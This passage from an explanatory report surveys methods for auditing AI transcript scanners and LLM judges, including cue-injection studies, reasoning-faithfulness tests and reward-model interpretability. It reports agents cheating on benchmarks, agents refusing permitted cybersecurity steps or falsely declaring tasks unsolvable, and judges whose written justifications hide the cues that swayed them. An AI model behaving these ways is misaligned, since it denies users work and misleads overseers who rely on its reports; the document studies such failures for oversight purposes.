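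Docent, from Transluce, is another tool for analysing transcripts. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, report that Docent's developers used it to find unsolvable benchmark problems and models that ignored instructions. Another group used it to study agents on nine benchmarks and found a data leak in one agent.

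### Accurate quotations, wrong conclusions

Mohl and colleagues built Scout scanners for four flaws that can invalidate a test of an AI agent, such as giving the agent access to the answers. The scanners graded each transcript from 0 (no evidence of the flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether agents pass). Human graders used the same scale.

One transcript is a simulated retail chat in which the customer is labelled "assistant" and the service agent "user". The customer asks which order contains a tablet, and the agent replies with the order number and a tracking number, which is ordinary customer service. GPT-5.4 cited the reply, repeated the tracking number correctly and gave the transcript a 3, on the grounds that the user had revealed information the assistant should have had to look up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted the roles correctly and gave a 0, as did the human grader.

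A program that checked the message number and the quoted digits would have accepted GPT-5.4's citation. A reader could find the mistake only by working out who was speaking.

Error messages can mislead in a similar way. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, leaves out the necessary software because installing it is part of the task. GPT-5.4 frequently treated the resulting errors as faults in the test. A reader who saw only the transcript might have agreed.

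Selective quotation is another problem that a text search can't detect. Suppose M4 had read, "I'm sorry you've had to contact us again. Our refund policy is on the website." A judge that quoted only the second sentence would have quoted M4 correctly but left out the apology. Linking to the whole message helps, but not if the missing context is in another message. M4 on its own suggests an agent who wouldn't help, but M6 shows that the customer got the refund.

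Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that a scanner can save time by stopping at the first match. They decided against this when looking for refusals, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. A scanner that stopped at M4 would miss the refund.

### Evidence that no single message contains

A citation, like a deletion, can't point to something the agent failed to do. For "little empathy", a link to M4 shows only one place where the agent could have apologised. To confirm that the agent never apologised, someone has to read all of its messages, which is easy in the refund chat but not in a long test log.

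Disproving such a claim is much easier, because a single apology is enough. An auditor can therefore run a second scanner that looks for any apology, then read the passages it cites. If the second scanner finds none, the claim is more likely to be true, though that scanner may also have missed an apology.

In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to run three scripts and read two labels from the resulting graph. Sonnet 4.6 cited the messages where the agent opened the plotting script, which already contained the labels, and added that the agent never ran the scripts. The human grader agreed that this was a serious flaw in the test. The citations support the claim that the agent saw the labels in the code. To check that it never ran the scripts, an auditor would have to search the rest of the log, which a program could do reliably if the log records every command.

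Other failures show up only when someone compares messages. In a software-repair task, an agent displayed an existing fix from the project's history in M69 and wrote its own fix in M86. Neither message proves much alone, since programmers often read a project's history. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the two fixes matched almost exactly, including an explanatory comment, and the human grader gave the transcript a 3. A useful citation here names both messages and describes the connection. Similarly, the complaint that the customer in the refund chat had to keep asking rests on M1, M3 and M5 together.

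Dubois and colleagues suggest dividing long transcripts into smaller parts, because language models often struggle with long inputs. But if M69 and M86 ended up in different parts, the scanner couldn't compare them.

Some of the evidence may not be in the transcript. Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave some agents access to the correct solution, but the transcripts rarely showed this clearly, and agents often worked out their own solution anyway. A contact centre has the same problem if an agent announces a refund that the payment system never sends.

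### The seven-step procedure

Auditors can check a citation they are given, but they can't tell from it what the rater overlooked. For that, someone has to compare the rater's results with human labels, including labels for transcripts in which the rater found nothing. Dubois and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and several other organizations, make this comparison part of a seven-step procedure. They illustrate it with a scanner for refusals:

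1. Define the purpose. They wanted to know whether they could trust the results of Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges.
2. Prepare the logs. They removed empty and incomplete runs.
3. Explore the logs. Scores were unexpectedly low, and reading some of the transcripts revealed that the agent sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals that used other words.
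4. Refine the question. They narrowed it to whether refusals were causing the failures.
5. Develop the scanner. An LLM judge sorted transcripts into no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. At first it sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of classifying the transcript, so they clarified the prompt.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example by rerunning the tasks that a model refused.

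On 400 transcripts labelled by the researcher, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal occurred. It chose the correct category from the four 99.0% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the model under validation but attributes these figures to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced them.

The researchers noticed in the validation results that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition of an indirect refusal and checked the revised scanner against the same validation set. A fair test of the revision would need new transcripts, because the old ones had prompted it.

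The near-perfect figures probably wouldn't carry over to a criterion like empathy. Dubois and colleagues considered refusals objective enough for one person to label, but they recommend several raters for subjective criteria, ideally ones who haven't seen the scanner's output.

The figures also don't measure whether the citations are accurate. A scanner could correctly report a refusal but link to the wrong message. To test citations, people would have to judge whether each cited message supports the claim and list the messages that the scanner should have cited. Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring citations because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. They say that citations reduce such errors, but they don't measure by how much.

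### Three reviewers and an average

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviews transcripts to find AI agents that cheat on benchmarks. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three language models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and examples of what to include and exclude. Each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers for each kind of cheating it finds. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

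Confidences of 9, 5 and 1 would meet that threshold, even though one reviewer was almost sure there was no cheating. The three reviewers might also have cited different messages. An auditor would need to see each reviewer's citations as well as the average.

The reviewers also receive the agent's original score and information about the intended solution, which should help them recognise a shortcut. But if a reviewer became more suspicious because the agent had passed, the message numbers it cites wouldn't show this. CAISI's description of the method doesn't include a comparison with human labels.

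### Agreement on harder judgements

Mohl and colleagues make that comparison with 742 human reviews of transcripts that they hadn't used to develop the scanners. They counted a grade of 2 or 3 as a flag. Because they deliberately reviewed many flagged transcripts, they adjusted the results to represent the whole collection. In the table, "found" is the share of human-confirmed cases that the scanner flagged, and "confirmed" is the share of its flags that people agreed with.

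| Flaw | GPT-5.4: found | GPT-5.4: confirmed | Sonnet 4.6: found | Sonnet 4.6: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could access the answers | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Answer format was unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Agent could guess the answer | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Tools failed | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

These results are much worse than those for refusals, and they vary greatly between models given the same prompts. About five in six of the tool failures GPT-5.4 flagged were false alarms. Some of the percentages are also very uncertain because the human graders confirmed only ten tool failures. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 74% runs from 42% to 100%.

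The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, but some flaws were difficult or impossible to find without that help. The graders also reasonably disagreed about what counted as a flaw, and discussed ambiguous cases until they reached a consensus.

Counting a flag from either model is one way to reduce oversights. This raised the share of unclear answer formats found to 61%, although people confirmed only 30% of the flags. For access to the answers, it raised the share found only slightly, from 70% with GPT-5.4 alone to 75%.

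Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts someone must check before a lack of confirmed flags means much. If a share p of transcripts contains a flaw, and a scanner detects it with probability s, the chance of finding no cases in n independent transcripts is

(1 − ps)ⁿ

If 5% of transcripts contain the problem and the scanner detects every case, the chance of finding none falls below 5% after 59 transcripts. A scanner that detects half the cases needs 119 transcripts, and one that detects 17%, the rate Sonnet 4.6 achieved for tool failures, needs about 350.

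## How does attribution differ from faithful reasoning, and do written justifications give either?

An attribution identifies which parts of the input the score depended on. A faithful account of the rater's reasoning would also give the steps that led from those parts to the score. In the refund chat, M4 has a Shapley value of −1.5, so the auditor knows that the message lowered the score, but not why.

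M4 is both cold and short. Suppose one judge takes off points for cold replies and another takes them off for short ones. Deleting M4 removes the coldness and the shortness together, so the two judges could give identical scores to all eight versions of the chat, and M4 would then get the same attribution for both. Rewriting M4 would reveal the difference (these scores are invented, like the others for this chat):

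| M4 | Judge that penalises coldness | Judge that penalises shortness |
|---|---|---|
| Short and cold, as written | 6 | 6 |
| Long and cold | 6 | 8 |
| Short and warm | 8 | 6 |

With the second judge, an agent could earn two points by padding a dismissive reply.

Rewriting a message is still a kind of attribution. It identifies more finely which feature affected the score, but doesn't show the steps the judge took from that feature to the score. Suppose the auditor establishes that the problem was coldness. The judge might have marked down empathy, taken the reply as a refusal to pay and marked down resolution, or capped the score at 6 because the agent was dismissive. The deletion scores rule out the cap, because without M2 the chat scores 7 if M4 is absent and 5 if it is present, and a cap alone would have lowered the 7 only to 6. But they can't distinguish between the first two explanations.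 The difference would matter if the company dropped empathy from the rubric, since only a judge that had marked down empathy would have a reason to stop penalising M4.

Suppose that someone changes the header from "Agent: trainee" to "Agent: senior" and the score rises by one point to 7. The attributions for M2, M4 and M6 can't show this effect, because the header was the same in all eight versions. The judge's justification doesn't mention it either. An auditor who compared the two explanations would find that they agree, since M4 has a negative attribution and the justification criticises the agent's empathy, even though both omit the header's effect.

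### Reasons before or after the score

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the input and the tokens before it. If a judge model writes "6" before its justification, the justification can't have influenced the score. It may still be accurate, as a person can sometimes explain a snap decision correctly, but the model is reconstructing its reasons after giving the score.

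Reasons written before the score can influence it. But the transcript and the header are still in the prompt, so a judge could write three sentences about empathy and then give the same score it would have given without writing them.

The header could also affect the score indirectly, by changing the judge's reasons. The word "trainee" might lead the judge to look harder for faults and write more about M4, and that criticism might then lower the score. In that case the remark about empathy did lower the score, but the justification is incomplete, because a senior agent who wrote the same messages would have received milder criticism and a 7.

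To test whether written reasons influence a score, someone can edit the reasons and leave the chat unchanged. If the judge's notes now describe M4 as warm and helpful and the judge still gives a 6, its notes on M4 probably made little difference. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. How much the model's answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially by task, so a company would have to test its own judge on its own rubric.

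### Planted cues

Usually nobody knows everything that influenced a judge, so it is hard to tell what a justification left out. Experimenters can test for omissions by adding an irrelevant detail, measuring whether it changes the verdict, and checking whether the justification mentions it.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with pairs of texts. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose the better text in each pair and explain why. They gave the two texts made-up labels, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. Then they swapped the labels and asked again, with the texts in the same order.

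The verdict shift rate is the difference in how often the judge chooses the first text under the two label arrangements. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift on the ELI5 answers was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

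Other labels attributed the texts to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. GPT-4o favoured answers from an "expert" over those from an unknown source by 18 points, and Gemini favoured "human" stories over those from a language model by 22. Some other differences were only 3 or 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

The cue acknowledgment rate, the share of justifications that mention the label as a reason for the verdict, was zero for both judges, both datasets and every label. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. Yet the labels did affect the verdicts. A shift of 30 points means that the verdict changed in at least 30 of the 100 pairs. In each of those pairs, GPT-4o gave reasons for preferring one answer, then gave reasons for preferring the other when only the labels had changed.

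#### When judges did mention the cue

A larger experiment found some exceptions. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on pairs from the same two datasets and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Despite the title, two of the judges often mentioned some of these labels. The results for "educated" and "uneducated" authors vary the most:

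| Judge | Answers: label mentioned | Stories: label mentioned | Stories: verdict shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% | 8 points |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 3.5% | 3% | 19 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58% | 6.5% | 35 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 76% | 13% | 74 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 1.5% | 65 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 5.5% | 46 points |

Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its justifications for the factual answers but in only 13% for the stories, although its verdict changed with the label arrangement in at least 74 of the 100 story pairs. It judged each pair under two label arrangements, so 13% is 26 of 200 justifications. Therefore, at least 48 of the pairs whose verdict changed had no mention of education in either justification.

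The date labels show a similar contrast. On the factual answers, Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 57% and 46% of justifications, and their verdicts shifted by 32 and 37 points. Both models mentioned the date often enough to have done so for every changed verdict, but the averages don't show whether they did. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the stories shifted by 71 points, but its justifications never mentioned the date.

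Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 18 points for the answers and 23 for the stories, while the acknowledgment rate was 10% for the answers and 2% for the stories. Judges may rely more on labels when quality is a matter of taste, which would be a problem for rating a criterion like empathy. But two datasets are too few to establish this, since they differ in many other ways.

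A judge can also mention a label that doesn't seem to affect its verdicts. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its justifications for the factual answers, but its verdict shift rate was only 3 points. Gemma-3-27B did so in 25%, with no shift. Ethnicity may still have affected some verdicts, because the verdict shift rate is a net figure. It would also be zero if the label had favoured Black authors in ten pairs and white authors in ten others.

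*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) distinguishes biases that a judge states from those it doesn't. Its example of a stated bias is a judge that favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. An auditor who reads that an answer won because of its sources can check them.

#### What the silence means

The prompt in both experiments asked for the verdict first and then a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, so the explanation came too late to affect the verdict. The prompt also asked about the merits of the response, not about what had influenced the judge. A person asked to argue that one answer was better would probably write about its clarity too, and might leave out the date. A judge asked to list everything it took into account might mention the labels more often, but the experiments didn't test this.

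This means that the zeros apply to one kind of prompt, and don't show that judges are unable to report such influences. But it doesn't make the justifications that auditors normally see any more reliable, because contact-centre tools also ask for strengths and weaknesses.

The results also concern pairs of short texts, and a label may sway a choice between two similar answers more easily than a score for a whole conversation. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues varied the header on real calls, they didn't measure whether the coaching notes mentioned it. A company could check this by swapping "trainee" and "senior" on only a few hundred chats, picking out those where the swap changes the average score over repeated runs, and searching their justifications for any reference to experience.

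### Telling the judge what is at stake

A label on a text at least looks like information about the text. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) planted a message about what would happen to the AI model that wrote the text, which has no bearing on the text's quality.

Three judges each labelled 1,520 single responses as safe or unsafe under each of four conditions, giving 18,240 judgments. The responses ranged from helpful answers and refusals to openly harmful material. One condition had no extra message. In the others, the judge was told that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low safety scores would be permanently withdrawn, or that models with high safety scores would reach millions of users.

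The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses as unsafe without an extra message, and 23.3% with the message about millions of users. Gupta and colleagues had expected this message to make judges stricter, and suggest that judges may avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But any extra message under the heading "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" might have had some effect, and the experiment didn't include a neutral one for comparison.

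Overall, the messages seem to make judges slightly more lenient, but the effect is weaker than the headline figure suggests. On the other safety benchmark, WildGuard, the same message made the same judge flag slightly more of the subtly harmful responses, by 2.4 points. Across the 72 combinations of judge, message, benchmark and response type in the full tables for the two benchmarks, the share flagged as unsafe fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The paper reports average falls of between 2.2 and 3.5 points for each judge and message, but averaging the figures in its full tables gives between 0.3 and 2.6.

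DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B writes out its reasoning before the verdict, so Gupta and colleagues could search that reasoning for signs that the model had taken the message into account. They report that a keyword search found none in 4,560 judgments, and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't detect this kind of bias.

That conclusion goes too far. In most of those judgments the message probably made no difference, so the judge had no influence to report. Even where the shift was 9.8 points, the net change was about 15 responses out of 150. The search may also have failed. Its keywords included "consequence" and "production", which ought to occasionally appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. A count of zero is therefore surprising, and someone should read a sample of the reasoning to confirm it.

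### Cue invariance

Planted-cue experiments can also test whether the justification changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if neither its verdicts nor its explanations change when someone alters irrelevant information and leaves the texts alone. In symbols,

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

X is the text under judgement, C is the irrelevant cue, r is the judge's ranking, e is its explanation, and φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how often it refers to fluency. The first line requires the cue to have no effect on the probability of each verdict, and the second requires the same for the average of the measured property. In the refund chat, X would be the six messages, C the header, and r a score instead of a ranking. The judge breaks the first condition if "senior" raises its average score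 from 6 to 7.

The experiment used pairs of summaries. Each label told the judge whether a summary came from a language model or from older software that extracts sentences. In most of the tests, though, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little real difference in quality. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they saw the pairs under five conditions:

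| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The correct labels |
| Flip | The labels the wrong way round |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carried no information |
| Reveal-after | The wrong labels, then the correct ones, with a chance to revise |

In the first method, the judges gave only a verdict and a short explanation. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary 540 times out of 1,000. With the correct labels, which credited the first summary to a language model, it chose that summary every time.

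With the labels reversed, Gemma still chose the first summary 800 times, which doesn't fit a preference for whatever a language model wrote. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose it all 1,000 times. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, though perhaps not by identifying the source.

#### Changed verdicts and changed explanations

Tapwal and colleagues found that, with the simple method, the five judges revised their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases after being shown the correct labels. These rates are hard to reconcile with the other results. Mistral-7B always chose the first summary, whether it was shown the wrong labels or the correct ones from the start. If it also changed 76% of its verdicts after the reveal, it must have switched away from the first summary. Some revisions may therefore reflect a tendency to change answers when asked again. Asking the judges to reconsider without giving them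 new information would have shown how many.

To measure changes in the explanations, the researchers looked only at cases where the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into an embedding and calculated

δ(x, y) = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2

where x and y are the explanations with and without labels. Identical explanations give 0, and opposite embeddings give 1. They also measured how often an explanation's wording resembled a description of the source that the label favoured.

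The average distance was about 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. By this formula, though, any value above 0.5 means the embeddings point in opposing directions. That would be odd for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, so the figures may be on a different scale. The second measure varied more between judges. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations matched the label, compared with at most 10% for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr.

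A separate test added redundant text to one summary. With the simple method, 30 to 55% of the explanations matched the planted cue, for instance by praising the longer summary's detail. Such praise would mislead an auditor more than not mentioning the length would, because it presents the padding as a strength.

#### Stable explanations can be false

A judge can satisfy both conditions and still give unfaithful explanations. Suppose the judge that penalises short replies always describes the fault as a lack of empathy. Changing the header doesn't affect its score for the refund chat or its explanation, so it is invariant to that cue, but its explanation is still false. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge this by calling cue invariance a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliable explanations.

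Passing the test isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness either. If a judge took off a point because the header identified the agent as a trainee, and its explanation gave that reason, the explanation would be faithful. It would still fail the test, because it would change when the header changed. A failure shows that something irrelevant affected the rating or the explanation, but the auditor still has to read the explanation to find out whether it mentions that influence.

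### Locking the evidence

Tapwal and colleagues tested two remedies. The first told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The second, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion for both summaries, with quotations to support them, and gives no verdict.
2. The notes are now locked. The judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
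3. The scores are combined into a ranking, with a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

The first remedy did little. Judges still changed 76 to 82% of their verdicts after the reveal. In the test with padded summaries, 48 to 70% of their explanations matched the cue, which is worse than with the simple method. The paper describes this remedy as reasoning before deciding, but the output format in its printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. Since the judges may not have written any reasons first, we can't conclude from these results that doing so doesn't help.

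Locking worked much better on the same measures. After the reveal, the judges changed 5 to 22% of their verdicts:

| Judge | Simple method | Criteria listed | Evidence locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

With padded summaries, only 15 to 26% of the explanations matched the cue.

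Much of this stability comes from ties. Judges with locked evidence declared a tie in 82 to 94% of the unlabelled pairs, and that rate hardly changed when labels were added. The two human checkers confirmed that a tie is the right answer for near-identical summaries, but a judge that always declared a tie would be cue-invariant and useless. The paper also compares language-model summaries with much worse ones, and the judges nearly always choose the better summary. However, it doesn't specify which method the judges used in that comparison, so it is unclear how well locking preserves their ability to recognise real differences. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

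The lock also has two weaknesses. In the printed prompt, the labels appear beside the summaries while the judge writes its notes, so they can influence what it chooses to quote. The judge is then told to work "using only the notes", but it may not follow that instruction if the labels are still in the prompt.

A company could build a stronger version for the refund chat. One session would read the six messages without the header and write notes quoting M2 for identity, M4 for empathy and M6 for resolution. A fresh session would then score the chat from those notes alone. The word "trainee" could affect neither the notes nor the score. Unlike an ordinary justification, the notes would also be a complete record of the information the second session had about the chat. The drawback, as with scoring Petri's quotations separately, is lost context.

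Even this arrangement wouldn't give the full reasoning, because the auditor would know that the rating of 6 came from three quotations but not why they led to a 6 rather than a 7.

### Visible reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, often at length, before they answer, and some tools let the auditor read it. The working looks more like a record of the decision than a short justification does, and it can influence the answer because it comes first.

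Most of the evidence on whether models' written reasoning is faithful comes from exam questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the visible reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Anthropic researchers had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

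These rates depend on how the researcher decides what counts as an acknowledgment. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. In another experiment that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

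The reasoning and the final answer can also differ in what they mention. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for keywords related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
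| Neither | 11.8% |

The models varied widely. For GPT-OSS-120B, the keywords appeared in 93% of the reasoning traces and in none of the 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 19.6% of cases. If judges behave similarly, an auditor who sees only the final justification misses a lot that the reasoning would show.

A keyword appeared in the reasoning in 88% of cases, but that figure probably overstates how often the models acknowledged being influenced. The keywords include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", and the reasoning typically runs to thousands of tokens, so it is much more likely than the answer to contain one by chance. A model may also mention a hint in order to dismiss it. "The agent is a trainee, but I should ignore that" would count as an acknowledgment, even if the judge then took off a point. Some models may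 have reached the hinted answer without using the hint, in which case not mentioning it would not be unfaithful.

None of these questions asked for a rating. A hint that supplies an answer is also easier to discuss than a header that makes a judge slightly more severe, so judges may mention influences like the header less often. If the reasoning behind the refund chat's 6 includes the word "trainee", the auditor can test the header's influence by changing it, but the header may have lowered the score even if the word doesn't appear. Newer models won't necessarily be easier to check this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's visible reasoning.

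## Can the rater's internal computation show why it gave the score?

An auditor who has a copy of the rater can examine the numbers it computes to produce a score. Because the score comes entirely from this computation, no real cause is missing from it, as one could be from a written justification. But it is hard to find out which of the numbers mattered and what they represent.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token after each one. Each layer has two components that add to these numbers. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other component, called an MLP, transforms the information already there. A reward model computes its score from the last token's final list, so that list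 has to contain everything the score depends on.

With access to the weights, one can also use gradients to estimate how much each part of the input text affected the score, as in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, but this doesn't show the computation between the text and the score.

### Dividing a reward model's score

A reward model multiplies each number in the last token's final activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

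r = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The activation is itself a sum of the token's embedding e and whatever each attention component (a) and MLP (m) added to it:

h = e + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₁ + m₃₁

Multiplying every term by w therefore divides the score among the components:

r = w · e + w · a₀ + w · m₀ + … + w · a₃₁ + w · m₃₁ + b

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library built around this sum. Just before the multiplication, the model rescales h by a factor that depends on the whole list. The shares add up exactly for the factor the model used on this text, but removing one component would change the factor and therefore all the other shares.

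### When the exact sum misleads

Nadaf tested whether the components with the largest shares also mattered most when altered. The test used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. Nadaf had the model score the better of two answers, but replaced one component's output with its output from the run on the worse answer. If the score changes a lot, that component mattered.

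The models were Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, two openly available reward models with 64 components each. Nadaf compared the size of each component's share with the size of its patching effect using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Pair of answers | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
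| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The shares didn't predict the effects, and on Skywork the components with larger shares tended to have smaller effects. For the helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the last three layers had the largest shares (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points) but almost no effect when patched. The largest effects came from the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53 points) and the first attention component (6.09).

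An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives the refund chat 4 points, all of them for the refund in M6:

| Component | Share of the score | Change if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early: registers the refund, in numbers that w ignores | 0 | −4 |
| Late: adds 4 points if the early component registered a refund | 4 | 0 |
| Backup: adds those 4 points if the late component didn't | 0 | 0 |

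The shares correctly describe where the 4 points were added to the sum. But the whole share goes to the late component, which the model doesn't need, and none goes to the early component, which the points depend on.

Nadaf gives the same two reasons for the real results: later components depend on the early layers, and parallel paths can compensate for a missing late component. However, compensation can't explain the result for Skywork's last MLP, because no component comes after it. Perhaps that MLP added about as much to the worse answer's score as to the better one's, so swapping its output changed little. The two methods would then disagree partly because they use different baselines, zero for the shares and the other answer for the patching effects.

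Patching isn't a perfect standard either. Swapping the first MLP moved Skywork's score by 30 points, although the two answers in a helpfulness pair scored only 6.4 points apart on average. The swap probably disrupted the model's processing of the text, much as deleting a message can leave an unrealistic conversation.

The correlations come from only one pair of answers per category, so the negative sign may not replicate. A larger study, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), found a weak positive correlation between a component's attribution and the effect of disabling it (0.31 across 41 LLM judges and 0.32 for reward models). In the judges, about 82% of the measured effect passed through other components, and a sum of direct shares can't show this indirect effect. Both studies support the conclusion that an auditor shouldn't treat the shares as causes.

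Even if the shares were reliable, they would be hard to use. In every category for which Nadaf reports the leading components, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs. An auditor who learns that it contributed most to the refund chat's score therefore learns almost nothing about that chat.

### Features with names

"MLP 31" doesn't mean anything to an auditor, so researchers look for parts of the activation that do. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. Researchers hope each feature responds to a single recognisable thing, such as an apology.

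Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM that computes its score directly from such features:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ

Each z is the strength of a feature in the text, and each w is that feature's learned weight. The version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one text.

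This sum is a better causal account than the division among components, because the model does no further processing between the features and the score. Setting one feature's strength to zero changes the score by exactly that feature's share. The design didn't reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 used as a judge.

The names of the features are less reliable than the sum. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activated each feature. It described feature 60427 as relating to communication, privacy and ethical considerations, and the paper's heading for it is "Ethical considerations". But one passage that activated it was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If this feature raised a service chat's score, an auditor would see credit for ethics when the agent may only have signed off politely.

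The researchers also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores for safe answers to dangerous requests rose, and other scores hardly changed. Part of this result is guaranteed, since changing a weight can't affect texts in which the feature is inactive. The test shows that the feature was active mainly in safe answers to dangerous requests, but it doesn't show that the feature's name describes what activates it.

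SARM is a new reward model, so it can't explain the scores of an existing one. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a reward model that they had already trained. They looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset:

s = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the feature's total activity in the preferred answers, B is its total activity in the rejected ones, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. This shows how the two groups of answers differ across the dataset, but it doesn't explain any one answer's score.

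The top-ranked feature also shows the problem with names. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its s was 0.59, so by the formula it was more active in the preferred answers. Perhaps the feature responds to refusals that mention the harmful request. An auditor who relied on the description would conclude that the reward model favoured harmful content.

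### What a judge's activations contain

An LLM judge outputs words rather than a weighted sum of its activations, so researchers often study those activations with a simple classifier called a linear probe. Like a reward model, a probe computes a weighted sum of activations, but researchers train its weights on labelled examples without changing the judge.

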